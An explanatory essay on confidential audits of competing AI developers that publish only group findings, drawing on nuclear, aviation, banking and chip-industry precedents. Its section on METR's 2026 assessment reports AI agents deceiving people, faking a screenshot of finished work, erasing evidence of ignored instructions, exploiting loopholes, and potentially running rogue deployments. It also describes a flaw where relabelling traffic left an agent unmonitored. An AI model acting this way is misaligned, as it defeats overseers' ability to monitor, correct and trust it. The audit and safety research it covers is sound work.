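# Confidential auditing of competing companies with aggregate-only reporting, and its use for frontier AI

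## What is a confidential audit of rival companies, and why publish only group findings?

In a confidential audit of rival companies, an independent auditor (also called an evaluator or assessor in writing on AI) examines the private designs, systems or records of several competitors and publishes findings about them as a group, without attributing any finding or figure to one company. The competitors audited under these common rules form an audit consortium, and the rule against attributing findings to any one of them is called aggregate-only disclosure. Nuclear power, aviation, banking and chip manufacturing all have versions of this arrangement. It is new in artificial intelligence, and nobody has yet settled whether an auditor can keep the companies' most valuable secrets from one another and still tell the public something useful.

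*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) as work in which an outside party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, both tasks need "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a chatbot that anyone can buy is not an audit in this sense, however good the tests are. The paper proposes auditing one company at a time and letting each company publish a summary of its own report, with the auditor attesting that the summary is fair. Aggregate-only disclosure replaces those named summaries with a single report on the group.

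### One auditor, four companies

Suppose four developers, Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunne, use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for internal work. Each has an automated monitor that checks the agents' actions and flags anything dangerous. No outsider knows how much of the agents' work the monitors cover. The four companies hire one auditor and agree to have it measure what share of each company's agent activity passed through the monitor in the last quarter.

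Each company first gives its information to the auditor. Arden reports 96 per cent, Brook 88, Calder 90 and Dunne 25. The auditor also gets raw logs, past incident reports and interviews with staff. It finds from the logs that Calder left out every agent on its second computing cluster, which means Calder's true figure is 71 rather than the 90 a questionnaire would have recorded. The auditor keeps its test questions secret from the companies, since a company that saw them could train its model to pass.

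Next, the auditor writes a separate report on each company and sends it only to that company. Calder's report explains the missing cluster, recommends a fix and gives the group average of 70. Calder can correct factual errors in the draft and repair the gap before anything is published. Brundage and colleagues would send the full text of each report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator.

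Finally, the auditor reports publicly that monitors cover 70 per cent of agent activity on average, that coverage varies widely, and that no company has tested whether an agent could switch its monitor off. The report does not reveal which company did what. The companies do not share information directly with each other at any stage.

### What the companies and the public get

The private reports are much of what attracts companies to the audit. Dunne learned that it is far behind, which it could not find out while its rivals kept their figures to themselves, and Calder learned that its own count was wrong. Outsiders also notice things that insiders have stopped questioning. Brundage and colleagues mention groupthink and the pressure on safety teams to sign off early to meet a launch date. They cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards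 and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers addressed before release.

An auditor could do all of that and still name companies in the public report, but leaving names out is meant to encourage them to take part and be candid. If the auditor published Dunne's 25 per cent under Dunne's name, Dunne would have good reason to stay away or show the auditor less, and Dunne is the company that most needs the visit. A consortium also spreads the burden. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies accept audits, the careful ones bear the burden while the companies with the weakest practices go unexamined. Whether companies actually become more candid is an empirical question, on which older industries have far longer records than AI.

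The audit gives the public a checked figure about the industry, where previously it had only the companies' own statements or nothing. Demanding that companies publish more would not achieve this. Some of the most dangerous systems may run only inside the companies that built them, where customers cannot test them, and a detailed description of a safeguard helps people who want to break it.

For some questions, the group is also the right thing to study. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wants to judge whether the frontier industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems acting in ways their developers cannot stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) contains a plan to assess each developer and combine the results into public, industry-wide assessments. METR did this in 2026 with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and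 OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it. For METR's question, knowing that some developer's monitor covers 25 per cent of the work matters more than knowing which developer it is. But an average doesn't help a hospital choose between Arden's model and Dunne's.

Public ratings, in which an outside group grades companies by name, would help the hospital more, but they are usually based on much weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessment of AI still relies on public information and publicly available products. A rater looking at Calder might have found the 90 per cent figure on its website but would have had no logs to check it against.

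Companies can also test each other's models. The testers know the field as well as anyone, but they work for a competitor, so Arden has good reason to show Brook's staff little more than it would show a customer. In direct information sharing, companies send one another incident reports or descriptions of attacks. No independent party has to check this material, the public may see none of it, and rivals see everything a company sends. In an audit consortium, the auditor examines each company's evidence without showing it to the company's rivals.

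### What a competitor could take

The secrets that an auditor might see differ a good deal in what they are worth to a rival.

| Secret | What it is | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a model | The model itself, ready to run, with no training bill |
| Architecture | The plan of the model's parts and their connections | A design idea, which still takes a training run to exploit |
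| Training methods | The choice of data, the order of training stages, tricks found by trial and error | Months of experiments saved, once its own engineers get the method to work |
| Safety data | Non-public test results, incident records, monitoring logs, descriptions of safeguards | A view of the rival's weak points and coming models, and material that could damage its reputation |

Weights are the only item on the list whose leak does its full harm at once. A competitor that copies them needs little more than suitable chips and software to run the model. A competitor, criminal group or hostile government can also train the safeguards out, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

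The weights of a large model fill a file far too large to memorize, but a training method may be short enough to explain in a sentence. For example, someone could mention over lunch which kind of data the company dropped and how much the model improved. Computer security does a lot to protect weights but very little to stop people from revealing a method in conversation.

METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four categories by sensitivity. The most sensitive category includes architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The next includes the outputs of unreleased models and hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which some companies do not show to customers). Weights do not appear in METR's categories, which suggests that an auditor can do a fair amount of work without holding them. Companies also guard architecture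 closely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an October 2026 arrangement that let six METR employees use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but kept model architecture off limits.

Some commercially valuable secrets are also evidence about safety. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person who knew of past dealings between developers and their reviewers said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an auditor reads a model's chains of thought for signs that it meant to deceive someone, but a competitor could train its own model on them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have chains of thought even at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, the one that gives outsiders the least confidence.

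### Four routes to a competitor

A secret that a company shows an auditor can reach a rival through the auditor's staff, computers, advice to other companies, or published findings.

Companies seem to talk most about leaks through staff. In the negotiations that Reuters covered, AI companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. This can happen without spying, if an auditor's employee takes a job at another developer the following year or just answers a question carelessly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists mistakes its own staff could easily make. Some are subtle, such as letting a meeting title show on the display outside a conference room, betting on a public prediction market with inside knowledge, or telling people that METR does *not* have access to some model. If an employee truthfully denies having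 access to Arden's and Brook's new models but declines to comment on Calder's, listeners can infer that the employee has access to Calder's.

An auditor's computers are an attractive target because they hold material from several companies. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran an app on a personal cloud server, and a flaw disabled the app's login without warning. An attacker got in, asked an AI agent there for its access key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. In May, hackers who appeared to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems for weak points. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data to anyone who found it. The viewer's database also contained some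 sensitive model data that should not have been there. An independent security researcher reported the bug. METR investigated with an outside security firm and believes that the attackers never found the bug and that nobody took sensitive data in either incident. Nothing in METR's account suggests that a competitor was involved, but thieves can sell or publish what they steal.

Like an auditor of rival companies, Mercor, a contractor that supplies specialists to help train AI models, worked for several competitors at once. In spring 2026 it confirmed a security breach through an attack on a widely used open-source tool. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, which cites WIRED. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also includes the training methods of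 leading models among the exposed material, but the evidence for that looks thin. A hacking group posted a sample of what it claimed to have stolen, and Mint lists Slack messages, ticketing data and two videos of contractors' conversations with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data.

Advice is harder to police, because it is part of what the companies want from the audit. Suppose the auditor sees at Arden an ingenious way of checking an agent's work halfway through a task, and a month later recommends halfway checks to Dunne. Dunne now has Arden's idea, even though the auditor never named Arden or showed anyone a document. Even asking Dunne whether it checks agents halfway hints that another company does. Brundage and colleagues count the spread of good practice among the main benefits of auditors who work with several companies,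 and note in a footnote that shared auditors can raise concerns about information spillovers. The same recommendation often does both. The public will want an idea that prevents accidents to spread, and Arden may not mind much, but it will mind a great deal if the idea also makes agents cheaper to run.

Published findings can reveal confidential information even when they name no company. METR asks its staff, except when they are speaking officially, not to make sweeping remarks about developers, such as that none of them has a model close to managing a certain task. If such a remark drew on confidential tests, every developer who heard it would learn something about all of its rivals. Figures can also reveal too much when the group is small. Dunne knows its own figure is 25 per cent, so it can work out from the published average of 70 that the other three companies average 85.

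Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The fear is reasonable. An auditor can vet its staff and secure its computers without making the public report less informative, but to make the findings safer it has to publish less. If it replaces "70 per cent on average" with "coverage varies", it protects Arden's figure but tells the reader almost nothing.

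## How have other industries reviewed competitors in confidence?

Nuclear operators, airlines, banks and chip makers have all opened confidential records to a common reviewer, and nuclear operators have done so for more than forty years. Their arrangements all differ somewhat from the hypothetical audit of Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunne. The nuclear industry's reviewer publishes almost nothing about individual plants. Airlines submit data but don't host inspectors. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and the university team that compared chip factories studied productivity rather than safety. But all of these reviewers keep each company's results from the public, and some of the arrangements have run long enough for us to ask whether safety improved.

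### Nuclear power: grades for chief executives only

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and the reactor partly melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The crew there closed off the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review their plants and spread such lessons.

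INPO works alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but it has no legal powers and belongs to the companies it reviews. At the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board included twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The members elect the board, and the board elects INPO's president. This structure suggests that INPO would be a weak auditor, because it answers to the people whose plants it criticises.

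About every two years, a team of INPO staff and specialists on loan from other operators spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch crews at work, read maintenance records and question managers. If they find a large enough gap, they write it up as an "area for improvement", as Jeff Place of INPO explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Between visits, INPO collects figures on everything from single components to the number of events at a plant, which a company can use to compare its reactors with the rest of the industry. The loaned specialists would be the hardest part to copy in AI, because Arden would have to let Brook's engineers walk through its offices.

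INPO also gives each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but shares them with the plants' chief executives as a group at a private meeting. The executives have to attend, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), which attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of top executives and to reviews that are "highly critical, yet private". Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 loses face in front of the people whose respect probably matters most in the business, and those people can put pressure on the plant's owner.

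Operators also have financial reasons to cooperate with INPO. They own a mutual insurer that expects them to be members and considers their INPO grades when setting premiums. Under US law, every reactor's owner must also contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. A badly run reactor in Ohio is therefore a financial risk to an owner in Georgia, who has good reason to lend an engineer to help inspect it.

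The regulator, the NRC, sees some of INPO's work. According to GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, two members of Congress asked in 1990 for a review of how the NRC dealt with INPO, and their letter said that INPO's evaluations could be useful to the regulator. The NRC and INPO still work closely, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's report under an international safety treaty. The public sees very little of INPO's work, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep the INPO reports in its files confidential.

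INPO's best-known failure happened at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheard in 1977. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold back the cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years, and rust from the lid had been clogging air filters. INPO's teams had visited during those years, and the NRC had full-time inspectors at the plant.

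It would be unfair to blame confidentiality alone for this, because the NRC also missed the hole, despite having full legal powers and publishing its reports. But confidentiality made it harder to judge INPO afterwards, because an auditor that publishes nothing about individual companies reveals very little about the quality of its own work. People living near the plant couldn't tell whether INPO's reviewers had overlooked the rust or had warned the owner without effect.

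America's reactors have run better since INPO's founding. They produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year to less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes. The NRC rewrote its rules after the same accident, owners closed or sold weak plants, and competition in some electricity markets began to reward plants that ran without interruption. Every US operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Researchers have run experiments comparing private and public reporting in hospitals, but not in nuclear power.

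### Aviation: pooled data and no inspectors

American airlines pool safety data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Seven airlines signed up when it began in 2007, and over 220 operators have signed up since, including operators of private aircraft and helicopters, according to ASIAS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the programme, but the data are held by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE is not an airline and cannot take away an airline's licence. NBAA, the business-aviation association, calls it a trusted third party, which reassures operators with privacy concerns.

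Airlines in the ASIAS programme send in flight-recorder data and the reports that pilots file about their own mistakes and near misses, but nobody inspects the airlines. Analysts combine this material with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic controllers' reports. ASIAS's *About* page describes how they "fuse" records of the same flight. If a pilot reports an alarming warning on approach, for example, analysts can use the recorder data to see what the aircraft did next and radar to see what else was in the sky. Since 2015, participants have allowed this matching for individual flights.

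Matching pilots' reports to recorder files makes the data much more useful but anonymity harder, because whoever does the matching has to know that both concern the same flight, and a date, route and aircraft type can easily identify the airline. Removing names from the finished analysis does not help an airline that distrusts the people who did the matching. According to ASIAS, MITRE safeguards the airline data in de-identified form to encourage wide participation, and the programme's founding rules restrict the use of sensitive data to improving safety. The promise not to use data punitively matters for pilots as well as airlines, because a pilot who expects punishment will not report an error that no instrument recorded.

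Each airline gets its own results privately and, since 2010, has been able to compare its performance with a de-identified industry norm, much as Calder could compare its 71 per cent with the group average of 70. The public gets warnings and safety measures that name no airline. For example, the FAA's first alert drawn from ASIAS data, issued in 2014, was about aircraft taking off with their wing flaps in the wrong position. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, also uses the analyses to choose safety measures for airlines to adopt.

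It is hard to say how much safer this made flying. MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) mentions an 83 per cent fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008, to which programmes like CAST contributed, and then quotes a former FAA head who credited ASIAS with a direct contribution to the country's safety record. MITRE runs the database and the FAA pays for it, so neither is neutral. A bigger problem is that ASIAS began in autumn 2007, the same season in which, according to its own timeline, CAST reported an 83 per cent fall in the fatal accident rate. ASIAS therefore cannot have caused that fall, whatever it has done since.

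Individual fixes are better evidence. ASIAS's first study looked at cockpit warnings that an aircraft was flying too close to the ground, and CAST adopted three safety measures as a result. In Denver, airliners landing on two parallel runways were setting off one another's collision alarms. After a decade of work on the problem, and with analysis from ASIAS, the airport adopted a three-degree approach path for one runway. The steps from the pooled data to the change in Denver are traceable, although the account comes from ASIAS and gives no figure for the drop in alarms.

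ASIAS did not prevent the collision of an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows that earlier records contained many warnings. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. An ASIAS review also found 85 pilot reports of close calls with helicopters there between February 2020 and October 2024.

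ASIAS had access to the data on those monthly encounters, but nobody there was actively monitoring them. PSA, an ASIAS member, reviewed the reports and alarm data it had. It did not notice the increased risk, and it could not see the encounter data that might have alerted it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted, no doubt partly because the systems had no standard definition of a close encounter. An AI auditor would have the same problem if Arden counted an agent's blocked attempt to leave its test environment as an incident and Brook did not.

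Helicopter operators around Washington were also largely unaware that they were setting off collision alarms in passing airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The NTSB blamed the FAA's lack of a process for telling the parties involved, rather than the anonymity of ASIAS data. Still, any auditor that reports on a group also has to get private reports quickly to the company that can fix the problem. An operator can do much more with a report that its own helicopter caused an alarm on a particular day than with a general warning about helicopters.

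More data alone would not have been enough. After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers and other staff at the airport tower proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the proposal. After the crash, the NTSB recommended a public database of close encounters and their locations. Travellers and local officials could act on that data when the FAA does not, and the database need not identify the airlines.

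### Banking: inspecting the models themselves

The European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models, or TRIM, is the closest case to an audit of proprietary AI designs. A bank must hold capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans and trades. To work out how much, it weights its assets by risk, using either a standard formula or, with its supervisor's permission, its own statistical model. Such a model estimates, for example, how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. Banks have reason to keep these models from competitors. They also have an incentive to underestimate risk, because lower estimates let them hold less capital.

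After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, supervisors worried that different banks' models gave different answers for the same risk. An inspector who looks at only one bank cannot easily see such differences. The ECB therefore drew up a common guide, standard data requests and a shared set of inspection methods, and between 2017 and 2019 it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) lists 161 investigations of credit risk models, 31 of market risk models, and 8 of models for the risk that a trading partner fails to pay.

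In each investigation, a team of ECB staff, national supervisors and outside support first examined a model at the bank. ECB staff and a national authority that had taken no part in the visit then usually checked the draft report, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. The bank received its report, followed by a binding decision with deadlines for fixing the faults. Specialists also compared the finished reports across banks and sometimes found further faults, which the ECB sent to the bank in a second decision. The extra checking made the results fairer, but it also let more people from more countries see each bank's model. An AI audit consortium would face the same trade-off. If only two people may see Arden's systems, nobody else can easily check whether they judged Arden as strictly as Brook.

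The public report does not link any finding to a named bank, but it does show which parts of the models failed most often, how serious the faults were and what the ECB did about them. For the retail lending models, for instance, inspectors raised at least one high-severity finding in 95 per cent of the investigations that reviewed estimates of losses after default.

The ECB also explains technical mistakes with invented figures. In one example, a bank has 500 borrowers and 25 defaults in its first year, rising to 2,400 borrowers and 55 defaults in its seventh. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly default rates, which gives 3.1 per cent. Dividing total defaults by total borrowers instead gives 2.7 per cent, because the later years have more borrowers and lower default rates. Inspectors found this error in several investigations. The example shows how the error makes a bank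 look safer, without revealing any real bank's lending figures. An AI auditor could explain a faulty test or a gap in monitoring in the same way.

Advice passed between competing banks publicly, through the ECB's guide to internal models. The ECB revised the guide based on its inspections and two public consultations, so what inspectors learned at one bank could become guidance for all of them. This is fairer than privately passing a good idea to one rival, though the bank that had the idea may disagree.

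Inspectors raised more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them of high severity. According to a separate ECB document, about a third of the findings had an estimated material impact on a bank's required capital, governance or risk control. The ECB had issued or was preparing 253 decisions, and 74 per cent of them restricted or modified the use of a model. Banks could also contest findings. In a separate review of how 55 banks governed their models, the ECB dropped one decision after the bank supplied evidence that settled the finding.

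TRIM raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12 per cent, or about €275 billion. The banks' main capital ratio, which divides their highest-quality capital by their risk-weighted assets, fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points. In its press release, the ECB (2021) said the banks held more risk than they had previously estimated. The ratio can fall this way even if a bank loses no money. A bank with €14 billion of such capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14 per cent. If inspectors conclude that the weighted assets should be €105 billion, the ratio drops to 13.3 per cent, and the bank has less room to lend or pay dividends.

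Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence that confidential inspection has an important effect, because the banks had to count more risk when they calculated their capital. It does not show that fewer banks fail as a result. The ECB was evaluating its own project and had no comparable group of uninspected banks. Its €275 billion figure also includes the effect of model changes that it approved during the same investigations. It had combined 81 of those investigations with reviews that banks had requested. The ECB acknowledges that some findings arose because countries had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear.

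### Chip manufacturing: rivals under code labels

In the early 1990s, after American chip makers had lost ground to Japan for a decade, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to study why some chip factories did much better than others. Robert Leachman and David Hodges led the Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing study, which covered factories in the United States, Asia and Europe. Unlike reactor owners, many of the factories' owners competed for the same customers.

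A factory filled in a long questionnaire, and a team of professors and students then visited. They measured how many silicon wafers survived the production line, how many defects the chips had, how long a wafer took to pass through the factory, and how much each machine and worker produced. They also asked how the factory was organised. The researchers did not need the chip designs for any of this, just as an AI auditor can do much of its work without the model's weights.

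The researchers published charts that identified each factory only by a code, so a company that knew its own code could see how it compared with the others. On some measures, the best factories performed several times better than the worst. No law required companies to take part. They did so because the university, which did not make chips, gave them information they could not get any other way.

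Figures published under code labels reveal much more than an average does. In the invented audit, a chart with bars at 96, 88, 71 and 25 per cent would show that one developer lags far behind, which the average of 70 hides. But if a competitor recognises factory 7 from its unusual size or one figure in a trade magazine, it can identify everything else published under that label as that factory's data. This arrangement is looser than aggregate-only disclosure, because each figure still belongs to one company even though the public cannot see which.

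The Berkeley study shows that fierce competitors will sometimes give a neutral party the figures they compete on, though it provides no evidence about safety, which it did not measure. A factory manager who learned that a rival lost fewer wafers had a strong commercial reason to catch up, but an AI developer that learns a rival spends more on monitoring may feel relieved.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

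The cases differ from an AI audit consortium in ways that affect how much weight they can bear.

| Arrangement | Size of the group | Do members compete on what the reviewer sees? | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator, with more than 90 reactors | Hardly | In law, yes, but its insurer and fellow operators would object |
| ASIAS | Over 220 operators, from seven at the start | Little, since airlines compete mainly on fares and routes | Yes |
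| TRIM | 65 banks | To some extent, since a better model helps a bank choose and price its loans | Not if it wants to keep using its own models |
| Berkeley study | A few dozen factories at most | Yes, since yield and speed decide what a chip costs | Yes |
| METR's 2026 exercise | Four AI developers | Yes for architecture and training methods, less for many incident records | Yes |

INPO's members can be open with each other largely because they compete so little. A reactor owner in Georgia loses no customers when a plant in Michigan learns to maintain its pumps better, and both may have bought their reactors from the same manufacturer. AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers. They could probably copy INPO's method for some accident reports and for security practices they want everyone to adopt, but they could not copy it for training methods. A private meeting of chief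 executives would also be a poor place to discuss a rival's unreleased model.

An auditor's power to compel cooperation matters at least as much. The ECB can withdraw a bank's permission to use its own model, so a bank that dislikes its inspectors still has to let them in. An auditor that relies on consent has to keep every company willing to come back. INPO's example suggests that a voluntary body can be strict if its members have strong reasons to stay. They share an insurer, legal liability for one another's accidents and a regulator that could shut them down. AI developers share the risk that one company's disaster brings harsh rules for all, but they do not help pay for the damage a competitor's model does.

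The size of the group affects how much an auditor can safely publish. A bank that subtracts its own figure from an average of 65 learns almost nothing about any one of the other 64 banks, whereas Dunne could work out the average of just three rivals. Even the ECB's group becomes small when it reports on one kind of model. Only eight banks had their models for trading-partner risk inspected, and every inspection produced at least one finding on how the bank checked or governed the model, so anyone who knows which banks were inspected knows that each had such a finding. ASIAS launched with seven airlines, nearly as few members as an AI consortium would have, but it did not introduce its industry benchmarks until three years later.

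Inspections can be done by government bodies or private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for airliners, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each on how uncertain the risks were, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how costly it was to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high. In aviation, for example, government bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security under government oversight.

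Stein and colleagues argue from this pattern that government bodies should take a direct part in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to the models' internal workings. They suggest that private auditors could handle governance, security and simpler tests under public oversight. Governments would need expert staff for this, potentially hundreds in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

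The argument has some force, since an official inspector does not depend on the company's goodwill for the next contract. But the comparison only describes how nine industries, nearly all of them in the United States, arrange their audits. As Stein and colleagues say, it does not measure whether the audits work. History and politics also shaped these regimes, along with risk. At Davis-Besse, government inspectors were on site every working day and had the authority to demand an answer about the rust, but they missed the hole.

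## Has anyone audited several AI companies this way?

METR came closest in early 2026, when it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, wrote a private report for each company and published one report on all four. This was probably the first time that an outside auditor had examined several competing AI companies from the inside and drawn one conclusion about them. But the public report was not strictly aggregate-only, because it attributes a fair amount to companies by name.

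Others have tried parts of the arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute has published results for many models without saying which results belong to which model. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models without an outside auditor and published the results under their names. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share warnings with each other privately.

### What METR examined

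Most outside tests of AI cover one model shortly before its release. METR assessed each company as a whole, including models that only the company's staff could use. An AI company may use a new model internally months before selling it. The risk then depends on what staff let the model's agents do and how closely they monitor those agents, so two companies with equally capable models can face quite different risks.

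For the assessment, which ran from February to March 2026, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used AI in their own work. They also answered METR's detailed questionnaire on capabilities, internal use and monitoring (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have let it use their models for free.

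METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could do serious harm, whether they would try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It measured ability with six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement and stealth.

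To judge whether agents would misbehave, METR collected 44 incidents from companies' published documents and private reports and from its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its task and how much it had done to hide this. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the work, or to appear to. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that argues for compulsory audits, describes an agent that faked a screenshot of a web app to prove it had finished the job. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

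The figure of 44 is a count of incidents, not a rate. Even if METR had broken it down by company, it would be a poor basis for ranking them, because a company that logs its agents carefully and hands everything over will add more incidents to the list than one that barely looks for them.

On safeguards, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching harmful behaviour. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of such behaviour, but they varied in quality and an attacker could disable or fool them. METR learned most about this at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the monitors from inside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw the researcher found. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming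 tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and left it unmonitored.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

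### One conclusion from uneven evidence

The reassuring half of that conclusion is a claim about every company in the group. It would be false if agents at even one of the four could have hidden a large rogue deployment. Readers therefore learn something about Meta even though the claim doesn't name it, and the claim can only be as reliable as METR's evidence on the company METR knew least about.

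That evidence was uneven. METR tested the internal models of all four companies, but the three-week attack on the monitors took place only at Anthropic, so METR had to rely more on what the other companies told it about their monitoring. A questionnaire would have missed Calder's second cluster, and it would probably miss a flaw like the one in Anthropic's labelling, since the people answering presumably did not know about the flaw. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. That claim is fair in comparison with testing a single model from outside, but weaker when applied to all four companies' monitors.

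### Where the public report names companies

The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, and includes material beyond the joint conclusion, some of which identifies companies. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) retells an incident in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software and then inserted code to erase the evidence. It also describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after being instructed not to cheat.

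Secure AI Now also quotes companies on their use of AI. Google reported that AI assistance played a part in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI said it was "now embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows". Either company could have put its statement in a press release. Rivals can learn almost nothing from these statements, and the public can learn little more.

The findings that name no company can be more useful. For example, METR was not aware of any company that imposed strict requirements for human oversight of its agents' actions. A legislator can act on that without knowing which of the four companies came closest to imposing them.

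But a finding about all four companies can also reveal something about each of them. METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that no company's most capable model could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This matters for safety because it gives a monitor something to read. Google can also infer from it that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not switched their best models to a design that reasons at length in hidden computations. That information is probably not very valuable, since most known models don't use such a design, but an auditor could not have published the finding without revealing it to rivals.

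There is no public report that one company's secrets leaked to another through this exercise. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because this was a single exercise and a design idea passed between companies in conversation would leave few traces.

### What the companies could control

According to Charnock and colleagues, the four companies let METR publish its report without their approval. Readers can therefore take the conclusion as METR's own, rather than as the most critical wording the companies would accept. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Even without a veto, a company can influence an auditor's conclusions by choosing which documents to hand over.

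Secure AI Now notes that the companies could also redact the appendices about themselves. A company could therefore remove some of the evidence for a conclusion that METR states in the main text, and readers might not be able to check METR's reasoning. A redaction could hide a trade secret or something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors should say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions, and that companies should not be allowed to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

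A later METR report, on the pace of AI development at Anthropic alone, shows how redaction can make a report less useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would also have given others a roadmap for going faster. The redactions limited METR's ability to give detailed estimates, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. In a report on several companies, heavy redaction by one could also lead the others to redact more. If Brook redacts half its appendix and Arden almost nothing, Arden has told its competitors more than they told it, and it may copy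 Brook next time.

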